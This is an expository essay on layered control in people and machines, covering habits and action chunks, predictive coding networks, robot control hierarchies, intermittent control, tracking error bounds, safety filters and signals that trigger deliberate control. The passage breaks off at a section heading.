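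Balleine and Dezfouli propose a hierarchy instead. With practice, several actions combine into a *chunk* that a planner can select as one unit. The 2021 editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of making tea. A regular tea drinker selects "make tea", then puts the teabag in the pot, adds water and pours without deciding on each step. The planner evaluates the result of the whole chunk but not the result of each step, so the tea drinker may add a second teabag if someone else has already put one in the pot.

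Combining actions into sequences can explain both capture errors and failures of the devaluation test without a separate habit system that competes with deliberation. A rat that has combined pressing the lever with going to the food tray may no longer evaluate the press separately. Balleine and Dezfouli cite an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues in which devaluation reduced presses on their own more than presses followed by a visit to the tray.

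They also tested the idea in people with the two-step task, by looking at the second choice, which most studies ignored. If a player has stored "ship A, then the left alien" as a chunk, a reward should make them repeat both choices, even when the ship lands on the other planet, where a different alien is on the left. Players did tend to repeat the second choice after a reward, but only when they had also repeated the first. They were also quicker when they completed the sequence (under 379 milliseconds) than when they broke it (over 437). Models that combined planning with model-free learning could reproduce the first choices but not the second ones, while a model with chunks reproduced both.

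The hierarchy resembles the two loops of skilled typing. But a chunk in this theory runs *open loop*, meaning that the result of one step doesn't change the next, so it can't protect the routine's result when something unexpected happens, as a compensating layer can.

Chunks may not account for all habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue from animal and human research that places, times of day and preceding actions can trigger habits directly, without any active goal. In Balleine and Dezfouli's model, such cues also suggest an action, but its expected result then encourages or stops it. The two positions differ most over whether an action can go ahead without that evaluation. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019), by Morris and Cushman, reports experiments that were designed to separate model-free learning from chunks and found evidence of both in the same people.

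Planning may also change how much a habit influences behaviour. In a 2026 study, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had 600 milliseconds to respond in situations where a practised sequence either helped or conflicted with their goal. By the best estimate, at least half of them adjusted the habit's influence to suit the situation. This is more like a goal setting the strength of a fast movement correction in advance than like two independent systems competing.

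*Two facets of automaticity* combined five datasets with 1,065 participants and found that people whose movements had become more automatic made fewer habitual responses. This is the clearest sign that habit and motor skill differ, because if both came from one fast layer, we would expect people with more of one to have more of the other. The paper distinguishes automatic execution (how a person performs an action) from automatic selection (whether they start an action and which one they choose). Concentration during training could also explain the correlation, since people who concentrate harder might both move more smoothly and make fewer habitual responses.

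## Are there really two layers?

Two layers may be too few if habit and motor skill are both fast but differ from each other, or they may be too many. Four rival accounts explain much of the same behaviour without a simple pair of layers: a continuum from easy to hard responses, a tall stack of control loops, one controller that looks far enough ahead, and one channel that makes a single decision at a time.

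How much these rivals matter depends on what "two layers" means. The weaker claim is that a model with a slow part and a fast part is a useful description because it predicts behaviour well. The stronger claim is that the brain contains two mechanisms, so one could change or fail while the other kept working. The weaker claim can be true without the stronger one, just as it is useful to divide 24 hours into day and night even though the change between them is gradual.

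### A continuum

In *predictive coding*, a theory of how the brain interprets its senses, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below. The network then adjusts its activity until the prediction errors are as small as possible. *Habitual and Reflective Control in Hierarchical Predictive Coding* (Kinghorn, Millidge and Buckley, 2021) uses such a network to argue that quick and deliberate responses need no separate circuits.

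Their network has four layers. The bottom one has 784 nodes for the pixels of a handwritten digit and one node for an action. Above it are layers of 300 and 100 nodes, and the top layer has ten nodes, one for each digit. A middle node is pulled from both sides. If all the weights are 1 and we ignore the network's nonlinear function, a node with value m changes in proportion to

(b − m) − (m − t)

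where b is the value below it and t is the value that the layer above predicts for it. If b is 1, m is 0.4 and t is 0.2, the pull from below is 0.6 and the pull from above is 0.2, so m rises. With b and t fixed, it settles at 0.6.

During training, the experimenters fixed the image, the correct digit and the correct action while the network adjusted its weights. In the tests, they fixed only the image and let everything else settle. They trained a separate network for each of three rules about when to act.

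| When the network should act | Correct actions | Correct digits | Effect on actions of removing the top two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image has a white bar across it | 100% | Low | Fell to 99.9% |
| The digit is a 1 | 97.4% | 80.8% | Fell slightly |
| The digit is below 5 | About 80% | About 80% | Fell sharply |

The second result is less impressive than it looks. Only about one image in ten shows a 1, so a network that never acted would be right about 90 per cent of the time. But the contrast between the bar and the "below 5" rule is clear. The lower layers alone can detect a bar, but sorting digits into two groups takes more processing.

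When Kinghorn and colleagues trained the networks with random noise in place of the digit labels, the actions were just as accurate, so the top layers don't help by naming the digit. They also built a seven-layer network that chose among ten actions. Removing its top two layers made no difference, and removing the next three reduced accuracy step by step. They compare this to driving, which might need only the lower layers on an empty road but the higher layers too on an icy one.

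However, the network only processes still images. Its actions don't affect its next input, and it doesn't plan. The experiment therefore shows a continuum between easy and hard recognition, which is quite different from a continuum between correcting a skid and choosing a route. Kinghorn and colleagues accept this limit but expect the same conclusion to hold for planning.

A continuum predicts that response times will lengthen gradually as a task gets harder. If there are two mechanisms, a task of middling difficulty should instead produce a mixture of quick and slow responses. Suppose a share p of responses are quick, and q(t) and s(t) are how often quick and slow responses occur at time t. The overall frequency is then

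p × q(t) + (1 − p) × s(t)

At any moment when q(t) equals s(t), p makes no difference, so the curves for all levels of difficulty should cross at the same point. If responses instead lay on a continuum, the whole curve would shift with difficulty, and the curves would generally not share a crossing. A common crossing would therefore be good evidence for two kinds of response, but its absence would be weaker evidence against them, because difficulty might also slow each mechanism.

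### A stack of loops

William T. Powers's *perceptual control theory*, set out in a 1973 book, has more than two layers. Each loop keeps a perceived quantity at a set point, and its output is the set point for the loop below. The lowest loops control quantities such as muscle length and tendon tension. Higher loops control the arrangement of the arm, then sequences of positions, and so on. Each level is slower than the one below it.

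Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin built a small two-level hierarchy in a robot arm with four motors, with four control loops at each level (*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, 2021). The lower level uses joint sensors to control the hand's sideways position, reach, height and angle. It runs 200 times a second with a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The upper level uses a camera and a drawing tablet to control where the hand appears in the image, and the pressure and angle of a pen. It runs 30 times a second with a delay of 180 to 190 milliseconds.

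Suppose the camera shows the hand short of its target. The upper loop raises the set point for reach, and the lower loop drives the shoulder, elbow and wrist until the arm extends that far. The upper loop needs no information about the joints. When the experimenters locked the wrist, the shoulder and elbow compensated without any change to the program. The arm also worked with a 12-centimetre stick on its hand and, less accurately, with the camera turned 30 degrees.

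The slow level in this robot is another feedback loop. The experimenters supply its targets, so it does no planning. A hierarchy with fast and slow levels can therefore do much of what human arms do without dividing the work into planning and compensation.

The robot is also a warning about counting layers from behaviour. Its designers know that it has eight loops on two levels, yet one equation with three fitted numbers describes how the hand moves:

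acceleration(t) = 40 × error(t − 0.185) − 27.5 × velocity(t)

The error is the distance still to go, and 0.185 is the delay in seconds. The robot covered 95 per cent of the distance to a target in about 1.45 seconds whether the target was 4 or 16 centimetres away, and the equation gives 1.47 seconds. In the equation, the time doesn't depend on the distance, because doubling the distance doubles the position and speed at every moment. People are much faster, and they take longer to reach distant or small targets. If a one-loop model fits this robot, then a one-loop model that fits a person can't show that the person has only one loop.

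A hierarchy with many layers predicts a series of correction times, one for each kind of quantity it controls, whereas a two-layer hierarchy predicts two groups. Researchers could test this by separately disturbing muscle length, hand position and the order of a sequence, and timing each correction. The arm's responses to a push begin in three phases, at about 20, 60 and 100 milliseconds, so two layers are too few if each separately timed response counts as a layer.

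In a strict stack, the higher loops act only through the lower ones, so weakening a low loop should also weaken the effect of every loop above it. In the cycling model, planning and reflex instead send separate signals to the muscles, so the planned turn should survive damage to the reflex.

Lesion studies in animals give only part of the answer. Matić and colleagues cite work showing that cats can learn to walk on a treadmill after surgeons have cut the spinal cord, so the lower levels can do a lot alone. They also cite rats with damage to the motor cortex, which moved well in stable surroundings but not in rapidly changing ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the cortex plans and the levels below it correct, because those lower levels should then have helped the rats cope with surprises.

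### One controller with the right horizon

In optimal feedback control, planning and correcting could be one calculation, because a policy that gives a command for every state of the body already includes what to do after a push. The main choice is then how far ahead the calculation should extend.

A *finite-horizon* controller minimises its costs up to a fixed end time. An *infinite-horizon* controller has no end time and uses the same feedback gains throughout. In Česonis and Franklin's mixed-horizon model, the planning controller is infinite-horizon and the executing controller is finite-horizon. If the executing controller's deadline were fixed, it would stop short when a cursor or target jumped sideways late in a reach, because the effort of hurrying would add more to its costs than the remaining error.

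When a cursor jumps by one, two or three centimetres, people's early corrections level off instead of growing in proportion to the jump. This result had puzzled researchers, but the two controllers together explain it. In the model, a larger jump lengthens the rest of the movement, which weakens the correction per centimetre because more time is left. For instance, if the corrections were 1, 0.7 and 0.45 newtons per centimetre, the total forces would be 1, 1.4 and 1.35 newtons.

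The model matched people less well in an experiment where the target also moved nearer or farther. When the target and cursor jumped at the same time, both people and the model corrected the cursor less strongly than when only the cursor jumped. But when the target moved away about 100 milliseconds before the cursor jumped, people corrected more strongly, while the model still corrected less strongly. Česonis and Franklin suggest that people had changed the costs they were minimising, which the model can't do on its own.

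Despite its name, the model gives little support for a single controller. It contains two controllers with separate weights for accuracy and effort, and Česonis and Franklin describe them as separate systems. But they also say that the mathematics prevents the two from sharing weights, so the separation provides little evidence about the brain. To support a single controller, a model would have to set its own deadline and reproduce the corrections with one set of weights.

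That requirement can be tested. If people have one set of priorities, researchers should be able to estimate it from undisturbed reaches and then predict how strongly the same people correct for a push. Rewarding accuracy should change the duration of reaches and the strength of corrections together, in the proportions those priorities imply. With two layers, either could change before the other. If a distracting task delayed a change of plan but left quick corrections working and still tuned to the old goal, that result would be hard to explain with one controller.

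### One decision at a time

When two signals come close together, people often respond late to the second. Psychologists call the interval in which this happens the *psychological refractory period*. A common explanation is that people can sense several things at once but can select only one response at a time. In *intermittent control*, the engineering version of this idea, a controller samples the situation, computes a plan and carries it out for a minimum interval before new information can change it. This leaves time for slow calculations to finish.

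*Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this also happens in continuous steering. Thirteen people used a joystick to keep one dot aligned with another, which jumped twice in quick succession at unpredictable times. The joystick set the first dot's position, velocity or acceleration. The experimenters fitted a linear model of each person's responses and let the delay differ from jump to jump. The results below are for second jumps that reversed direction.

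| What the joystick set | Usual delay | Second response late for gaps up to | Largest extra delay, from a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 176 ms | 250 ms | 157 ms |
| Velocity | 230 ms | 350 ms | 204 ms |
| Acceleration | About 280 ms | 550 ms | About 260 ms |

A second experiment found the same effect in whole-body movement. In *Interfacing sensory input with motor output* (2013), eight people swayed to make a marker on their head follow a target, and their second responses were late for gaps of up to 500 milliseconds.

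A continuous linear controller with fixed settings would respond to both jumps with the same delay, so these results rule it out. They don't rule out every continuous controller. For example, the finite-horizon controller's gains change during a movement, so its second correction might start weakly and appear to start late.

The evidence for a strict single channel is weaker than the evidence for the delay. If a plan occupied the channel for 350 milliseconds and a second jump came 100 milliseconds after the first, the second response should wait an extra 250 milliseconds. This extra delay should grow by one millisecond for every millisecond cut from the gap between jumps. In the joystick experiment it grew more slowly. Van de Kamp and colleagues can explain this if people also start new plans in response to their own errors, or merge two jumps that come very close together. But with these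 additions, the model can produce almost any rate of growth between zero and the strict prediction.

The direction of the second jump also mattered. When the joystick set velocity or acceleration, a second jump in the same direction caused no detectable extra delay. The researchers suggest that people can adjust a plan already under way but need a new plan to reverse direction, which is close to the distinction between correcting and replanning.

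Another supposed sign of intermittent control is that people who follow a slow target move in two or three small bursts a second. Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency*, showed that a continuous loop can produce such bursts. Suppose corrections take 0.3 seconds and an error swings from one side to the other and back every 0.6 seconds. Each correction arrives when the error has reversed, and so makes it worse. The main frequency of the bursts should therefore be

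1 / (2 × total delay)

With added delays of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the predicted rates are about 1.7, 1.25 and 1 burst a second. The eight people in the experiment produced about 2, 1.4 and 1. A fixed internal clock would not have slowed as the delay increased. But the result doesn't explain why a second response is late, since a continuous linear loop has no refractory period.

A stronger test of the single channel would reverse the target and push the arm a tenth of a second later. If everything passes through one channel, the response to the push should be delayed. If there is a separate fast layer, the muscles should respond at the usual 20 and 60 milliseconds. Van de Kamp and colleagues would probably expect the second result, because they allow for fast, continuous reflexes beneath the intermittent planner. Their account therefore has two layers, and the slow one works in steps.

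The remaining disagreement is about where decisions occur. *Visuo‐manual tracking* places them inside the feedback loop, every 200 to 500 milliseconds, rather than in an outer layer that chooses an action for the loop to carry out. If this is right, the slow layer takes part in the visual corrections as well as setting their goal.

### What the usual evidence can prove

Kinghorn's network and Matić's robot help check the evidence from people, because their designers know how they are built. Removing the network's top two layers made it much less accurate at one task but hardly affected another, even though the whole network follows one rule. So a *dissociation*, in which damage affects one ability more than another, doesn't establish that there are two mechanisms. A double dissociation, in which one injury spoiled planning but spared correction and another did the reverse, would be stronger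 evidence. Planning and correction would each need a route to the muscles that didn't depend on the other. That would count against both a strict stack and a network in which every action depends on the same lower layers, but it wouldn't show that there were only two mechanisms.

Additive errors are weaker evidence for two layers, since any linear controller produces them, as the cycling experiment illustrated. Errors that fail to add don't rule out two layers, because separate loops can compete for the same muscles. The refractory period also breaks additivity, because the response to two jumps in quick succession isn't the sum of the responses to each. Comparing average errors over a whole ride could easily miss delays that last a fraction of a second.

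Different response times rule out a single pathway with one fixed delay, but not a single system. In Kinghorn's network, for example, the action settled sooner than the digit. Conversely, the robot has two very different delays, but the equation for its hand needs only one.

Timing is the most convincing evidence for two layers when anatomy supports it. The best case for a separate mechanism is the 20-millisecond muscle response, which is too quick to involve the brain. The boundary is much harder to find above the spinal cord. The corrections that begin at 60 milliseconds already depend on the goal and partly use the same motor cortex as voluntary movement. "Two layers" is a useful description here, but nobody has shown that the layers are separate mechanisms.

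## What should the layers tell each other?

An engineer who builds a layered controller has to decide which signals the layers exchange. Matni and colleagues list this as an open question in their field, since no general method exists for choosing them. The choice affects how much the slow layer has to calculate beforehand and how freely the fast layer can adapt to unexpected events.

### Set points, paths, limits and weights

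Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a tree in the middle of a wide trail. The slow layer could send the fast layer any of four kinds of command.

| Command | Example | What the fast layer works out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Ride one metre to the left of the tree | How to get there | The route in between may be a bad one |
| Path | Follow this curve at this speed | How to correct deviations from the curve | The slow layer has to find a curve that the bicycle can follow |
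| Limits | Stay at least half a metre from the tree | Everything else | Limits don't give a destination |
| Weights | Mostly pass on the left, but also keep up with the rider in front | The combined movement | A blend of two good actions can be a bad one |

A path often comes with a feedforward command, to which the fast layer adds its own correction. A path that specifies where the robot should be at each moment causes trouble after a delay. If someone holds the robot back for two seconds while its path advances at one metre a second, the robot ends up two metres behind and the fast layer will rush it to catch up. With only a set point, the robot would carry on from where it was.

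*Waypoints* are a compromise between a set point and a path. In Matni and colleagues' arena example, the centre of each grid cell on the robot's route becomes a waypoint. The planning layer only has to keep within half a cell's width of each waypoint, so it can round off the corners.

A slow layer that sends weights for blending controllers' commands can reuse controllers that already work, and it doesn't have to calculate a path. But if one controller steers safely around a tree to the left and another to the right, an equal blend of their commands steers straight into it.

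### How people chase two targets at once

People nevertheless seem to blend goals much of the time when they chase moving targets. In *Neural basis of compositional control*, Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026) studied 50 healthy people and 19 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical monitoring. The participants used a joystick to chase fleeing squares on a screen. Each square's colour showed its speed and value, and faster squares were worth more points. A trial ended when the participant caught a square, or after 20 seconds.

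The researchers modelled the joystick movements as a mixture of two controllers, one for each target:

u = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂

Here u is the acceleration of the player's marker. It would be u₁ if the player chased only the more valuable target and u₂ if the player chased only the other. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. If u₁ is 10 units to the right, u₂ is 10 units upwards and w is 0.7, the marker accelerates by 7 units to the right and 3 upwards. A higher layer, the *meta-controller*, changes w during the chase.

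Chericoni and colleagues compared this model with two rivals, one in which a single controller had full control at any moment and one in which a single controller chased a weighted average of the two targets. The blend of controllers was the most probable of the three, with an average probability of 84 per cent. The evidence against the averaging model depends on people reacting more strongly to one target than to the other, because if they reacted equally strongly to both, chasing the average would produce exactly the same movement as blending two controllers.

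The researchers counted any weight between 0.15 and 0.85 as a blend. By this measure, people spent 36 to 43 per cent of the time in a blend and the rest chasing one target. Some of the blending could be an artefact, because the method fits a smooth curve to the weight and would make a sudden switch look gradual. But the weight crossed 0.5 only about once per trial, and trials lasted 6.7 seconds on average, so even if each crossing took half a second, crossings would fill only about 8 per cent of the time. A more serious problem is that almost any weight fits the movement when chasing either target would require nearly the same acceleration.

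The researchers tested the method on simulated players whose weights they had set. The correlation between the true and estimated weights averaged 0.57, although it was close to 1 in many trials. Estimated switching times were right on average, and most were within about 90 milliseconds of the true times.

The method was worse at identifying what each controller responded to. The controller that best fitted people's behaviour reduces both the distance to the target and the difference in velocity. When simulated players used this controller, the method identified it only 43 per cent of the time, often confusing it with versions that also use accumulated past error or a prediction of the target's next position. The study is therefore better evidence that people blend two pursuits than it is of how they carry out each one.

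The researchers also recorded single neurons in three brain regions while the patients switched from one target to the other. They tried to infer the direction of each switch from the neurons' activity. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Region | Neurons recorded | Activity around a switch | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 254, in 15 patients | Some neurons became more active until the switch; activity revealed its direction at the start (61%) and end (62.5%) | Changing the weights |
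| Hippocampus | 546, in 18 patients | A weaker, earlier rise; activity revealed the direction only at the end (64%) | Keeping track of the current blend and helping to plan |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 103, in 7 patients | No clear rise; activity didn't reveal the direction | Supplying the current values of the targets |

Players tend to switch in particular circumstances, such as soon after they start chasing a target, so activity before a switch might reflect those circumstances rather than the switch itself. After the researchers corrected for this, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex still predicted the switch in the last 100 milliseconds before it happened, while activity in the hippocampus did not. This supports the idea that the two regions have different roles, but recordings alone can't show that either one causes the switch.

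The limited role for the orbitofrontal cortex is less certain. The activity of about 40 per cent of its neurons varied with the weight, compared with 17 per cent in each of the other regions. Chericoni and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain why they could not read the direction of a switch from this region, but they had far fewer neurons from the orbitofrontal cortex than from the other regions.

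It is also unclear whether the meta-controller is slow. Baylor College of Medicine, where the team recorded the patients, describes it as continuously adjusting the importance of each goal. The study supports the idea that an upper layer can direct the controllers below it by setting weights, but it doesn't show that the upper layer updates less often than they do.

### What can go back up

The most complete signal a fast layer can send up is the machine's state, meaning its position, velocity and anything else that affects what it will do next, but planners usually work with a summary of it. Matni and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose full state takes 36 numbers, while its planner uses ten.

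The tracking error contains less information, but a slow layer that has stored its own path can work out the robot's position from it. If the path puts the robot at 3 metres and the robot is 0.2 metres behind, it is at 2.8 metres. A large error can also signal the need for a new plan. But a small error doesn't show how much effort the fast layer needed to keep it small.

The slow layer may also be unable to tell where an error came from. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) describes a planner that reads the measurable quantities at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. Its model assumes perfect tracking, so all deviations count as prediction error, whether they come from poor tracking, a disturbance or a fault in the model. This keeps the interface simple, but a planner that receives only the total error can't distinguish a passing gust of wind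 from a lasting problem such as a worn tyre.

### Why the slow layer has to wait

A reading from below can mislead the slow layer if the fast layer is still carrying out the last command. Suppose that at every tick of a clock, the fast layer closes half the gap between the position x and the set point s. The position should be 1, and the slow layer corrects any remaining error by adding it to the set point. If the slow layer acts at every tick, on a reading taken before the fast layer has responded, then

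x(t+1) = x(t) + ½[s(t) − x(t)]

s(t+1) = s(t) + [1 − x(t)]

The position starts at 0 and the set point at 1. After one tick the position is 0.5, but the slow layer has used the old reading of 0 and raised the set point to 2. The table compares this with a slow layer that waits five ticks between corrections.

| Tick | Set point, corrected every tick | Position, corrected every tick | Position, corrected every five ticks |
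|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 2.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.41 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −0.42 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 1.02 |

When the slow layer makes a correction at every tick, the position keeps swinging between about 0 and 2, because the slow layer is correcting errors that the fast layer is already removing. When the slow layer makes a correction every five ticks, the position reaches 0.97 before the next correction and then stays within about 0.03 of the target.

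The position would also settle if the slow layer acted at every tick but added only half the error, or if its readings were up to date. Even so, engineers often rely on a large difference in speed, called a *separation of time scales*, because it lets them design the layers separately. They can design the slow layer as if the fast layer has already finished correcting, and the fast layer as if the set point stays still.

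*A Robust Control Architecture for Multirate Systems and their Interconnections* (Berberich, 2026) gives conditions under which a linear system is stable even if its layers run at similar speeds. Each layer has a clock that measures the time since its last update. Updates can be irregular, as long as the intervals between them stay within known limits. The designer uses a computer to look for a measure of deviation that shrinks between updates and never grows when one occurs. If such a measure exists, the system is stable for every permitted timing.

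One of Berberich's examples is a small power grid with six different and varying update rates. But the calculation requires analysing all the layers together, and it generally grows exponentially with the number of clocks. The rates don't strictly have to differ, but making them very different may let a designer avoid that analysis.

### Planning around a guaranteed error

The wheeled robot's planner left a margin for tracking error, but without a guarantee that the margin was wide enough. A *tracking bound* provides that guarantee. It is a distance ε that the tracking error never exceeds, so the planner can use it as the margin. In a corridor 0.75 metres wide, a bound of 0.23 metres, applied on each side, leaves a strip 0.29 metres wide for the path.

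Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, proved such a bound for a linear machine whose planner uses a simpler linear model. The model has a state x̄ and a command ū, and the machine has a state x and a command u. The two share an output, such as position. The proof assumes that

- the controller can measure both states directly
- feedback can stabilise the machine
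- the machine and the model start with the same output
- no disturbances act on the machine
- a matrix P converts each state of the model into a machine state with the same output, and the machine can keep up with the converted state when the planner's command is zero.

The fast layer's command is

u = Rū + Qx̄ + K(x − Px̄)

Rū passes on the planner's command, Qx̄ keeps the machine moving with the model, and the last term corrects the difference between the machine's state and the converted one. To bound the error, Stamouli and colleagues use a quantity V that measures this difference and is never smaller than the squared distance between the two outputs. The controller makes V shrink whenever it is larger than (γ‖ū‖)², where ‖ū‖ is the size of the planner's command and γ is a constant that depends on the two models and the controller. This gives the bound

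ε = max{√V(0), γū_max}

where V(0) is the largest value that V can have at the start and ū_max is the largest command the planner may give. If the machine starts in step with the model, V(0) is zero and the bound is proportional to ū_max. With the same controller, a planner that halves its largest command also halves the margin it needs.

The main theorem applies if the planner keeps its path at least ε inside the safe region and leaves the machine enough force for corrections. The machine then stays within ε of the planned output at every tick of the fast layer and is inside the safe region at every tick of the slow layer. If Q is zero, the machine's commands also stay within their limits at every fast tick. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine is in the safe region between slow ticks, because the plan could leave the region between two safe points.

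Stamouli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a maze whose corridors are at least 0.75 units wide. The planner runs once a second. If the fast layer also ran once a second, the bound would be 0.83 and no free space would remain. At two or more updates a second, the bound is at most 0.23 and the robot can reach its target. Faster updates tightened the bound further but left the planner with weaker commands, so the researchers chose two a second. The fast layer ran at only twice the planner's rate, compared with twenty times in the lunar descent.

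The planner in this design receives no information from the robot during the journey. It plans from the position of its own model and relies on the bound to guarantee that the robot is nearby. This is safe only because the proof assumes there are no disturbances. A shove could push the robot outside the bound, and the planner would not adjust its plan in response.

*Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (Li, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) extends tracking bounds to nonlinear machines with disturbances. The researchers train one neural network to track the path and another to measure the error. Whenever the measured error is above a threshold, it must shrink under every permitted command and disturbance. A solver searches for exceptions, and the researchers add any it finds to the training data and retrain. In a simulation with a wind disturbance of up to 0.1 metres a second in each direction,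 a drone avoided all the obstacles when the researchers enlarged them by the learned bound.

The guarantee covers only the range of errors the solver searched, and only to the solver's numerical precision. The procedure stops after a set number of rounds, even if exceptions remain, so a designer has to check why it stopped.

A guaranteed bound must cover the worst case, so it can be much larger than the usual error. Schitz, Dauer and Mercorelli (2026), in *Trajectory Tracking Control Design for Autonomous Helicopters with Guaranteed Error Bounds*, compared three controller designs. All three kept a simulated helicopter within its bounds, but there was a trade-off between tracking performance and how conservative the bounds were. A controller that tracks slightly worse in ordinary flight might therefore leave the planner more room, if its guaranteed bound is smaller.

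### Changing a command as little as possible

A tracking bound restricts the path before the machine sets off. A *safety filter* works during the movement, and changes each command as little as possible to keep the machine in a safe set. The designer describes this set with a function h that is positive inside it and zero at its edge, such as the distance to a wall. If the planner wants a velocity v_d, the filter sends on the velocity v that

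minimises ‖v − v_d‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The condition limits how fast the machine can approach the edge. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot four metres from a wall can approach it at up to two metres a second, and a robot one metre away at up to half a metre a second. If the planner commands one metre a second, the filter passes the command unchanged until the robot is two metres from the wall, then slows the robot down.

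Matni and colleagues describe experiments in which the same filter kept a drone and a four-legged robot away from obstacles. The two machines move very differently, but the filter chooses only a velocity, and each machine's own controller produces it.

No machine reaches a new velocity instantly, so the filter is safe only if the fast layer tracks well enough. Suppose the velocity error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so that a larger λ means faster tracking. For a robot near a wall, the theorem that Matni and colleagues present guarantees safety if λ is greater than α and the initial distance is at least

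(initial velocity error)/(λ − α)

If the error starts at one metre a second and α is 0.5, the robot needs half a metre of clearance when λ is 2.5, two metres when λ is 1, and ten metres when λ is 0.6. When λ is 0.5 or less, the theorem gives no guarantee. The filter therefore needs its own separation of time scales, in which the fast layer removes velocity errors faster than the filter lets the robot approach the wall.

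Each additional layer that tracks the one above it further reduces the safety margin. The design in *Constructive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Underactuated Systems* (2026) has two such layers and subtracts a separate tracking term for each.

A filter also can't plan. If the goal is directly behind an obstacle, the filter will stop the robot in front of the obstacle, safe but stuck. The filter may also call for more force than the motors can produce. Matni and colleagues note that when a designer includes motor limits in the calculation, the filter can't always satisfy both those limits and the safety condition.

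An experiment with a four-legged robot on stepping stones suggests that safety limits work best in both layers. With limits in both the planner and the fast layer, the robot didn't miss a stone in 140 steps. It failed five times with limits only in the fast layer, and six times with limits only in the planner. If those runs were about as long, the robot failed on roughly 4 per cent of steps. The counts are small, but it makes sense that each layer prevents some failures that the other misses, since the planner looks ahead with a rough model and the fast layer uses a full model without looking ahead.

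### What a simple planning model costs

A simplified model saves time but requires wider margins. In the planner's model of the maze robot, acceleration could change instantly, while the real robot could change it only gradually. The robot strayed most from the plan when the plan changed direction. Since the planner used one bound for the whole maze, it kept the same margin in straight corridors, where the robot needed less. The margin put part of the target area out of reach and ruled out the starting point of an earlier run, in which the robot had entered the unsafe area because the planner left no margin.

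A single bound also has to cover the most demanding command. Suppose a planner plans as if a cart can stop instantly, when the cart actually needs 25 centimetres to stop from one metre a second, braking at two metres per second squared. With a fixed margin of 25 centimetres on each side, the planner would reject a gap 40 centimetres wider than the cart. At half the speed, the cart could stop in about 6 centimetres and fit through the gap. A planner with a separate margin for each speed could use the gap, but it would have more possibilities to search.

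A more realistic planning model can recover some of the lost space. Matni and colleagues report that the four-legged robot moved less cautiously around obstacles, while remaining safe, when its planning model included the direction it faced instead of treating it as a point that could instantly move in any direction. But a more detailed model usually takes longer to search, and Stamouli and colleagues leave open how much detail is worth the extra time.

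## When should the slow layer step in?

A slow layer that steps in too often disturbs corrections the fast layer is already making, but one that waits too long leaves a bad plan in place. The psychologist Thomas Goschke describes a similar dilemma within deliberate control. An agent that shields its goal from distraction acts steadily but may miss a change that matters, while watching for such changes lets it switch goals quickly but makes it easily distracted. No setting avoids both mistakes, so the best balance depends on how often a change matters and how much harm missing one would do.

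Researchers have proposed three main signals that could trigger deliberate control: conflict between responses, the expected benefit of control, and the reliability of each system's predictions.

### Conflict between responses

In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain monitors conflict between incompatible responses and strengthens deliberate control when conflict is high. For two responses with activations a₁ and a₂, conflict is proportional to

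a₁ × a₂

Multiplying activations of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.09, while multiplying 0.8 and 0.7 gives 0.56. This signal takes little computation because the monitor doesn't have to compute which response is right.

A common test is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word. They are slower when the two disagree, as when the word "red" appears in green. If conflict strengthens control, a mismatch should slow people less when it follows another mismatch. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (Ritz, Leng and Shenhav, 2021) cites many experiments that found this effect. In one, by Egner and Hirsch, people responded to faces, and a brain area that processes faces was more active after high-conflict trials. But if successive trials share a stimulus or response, memory of the last trial could produce part of the effect, so a good test has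 to avoid such repetitions.

Conflict also doesn't signal an error when no other response competes with the wrong one. A driver who has forgotten about the milk turns left for home without any conflict, because the routine for turning right is barely active.

### Benefit less cost

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2013 that the brain chooses the kind and amount of control with the highest expected value, which is

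Σ P(outcome | control, situation) × value(outcome) − cost(control)

Suppose a fall counts as −100 points for a cyclist. Riding automatically carries a 10 per cent risk of falling, so its expected value is −10. Moderate attention cuts the risk to 5 per cent but subtracts 2 points for effort, for a total of −7. Full attention cuts the risk to 3 per cent but subtracts 6 points for effort, for a total of −9, so moderate attention is best. Beside a cliff, where a fall might count as −1,000 points, the totals in the same order are −100, −52 and −36, so full attention is best.

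Ritz and colleagues describe a test in which people did a Stroop task at their own pace while the experimenters varied the reward for correct answers and the penalty for errors. A model that maximised earnings per unit of time, less a deduction for effort, predicted that larger rewards would make people process the colour faster and answer on less evidence, while larger penalties would make them wait for more evidence but hardly change their processing speed. Estimates from people's speed and accuracy matched both predictions.

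Both results would be hard to explain if incentives simply made people try harder. However, nobody can directly observe how much effort deters people, so a theorist has some freedom to choose a value that fits. The calculation itself also takes effort, and the brain would have to start it before knowing whether it was worthwhile. A signal that takes little effort to produce, such as conflict, could solve that problem by prompting the calculation.

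The slow layer also has to choose what to adjust. In another experiment that Ritz and colleagues describe, people judged the colour of moving dots and ignored their direction. Rewards mainly made them more sensitive to colour, while high conflict on one trial mainly made them less sensitive to motion on the next.

### Which system to trust

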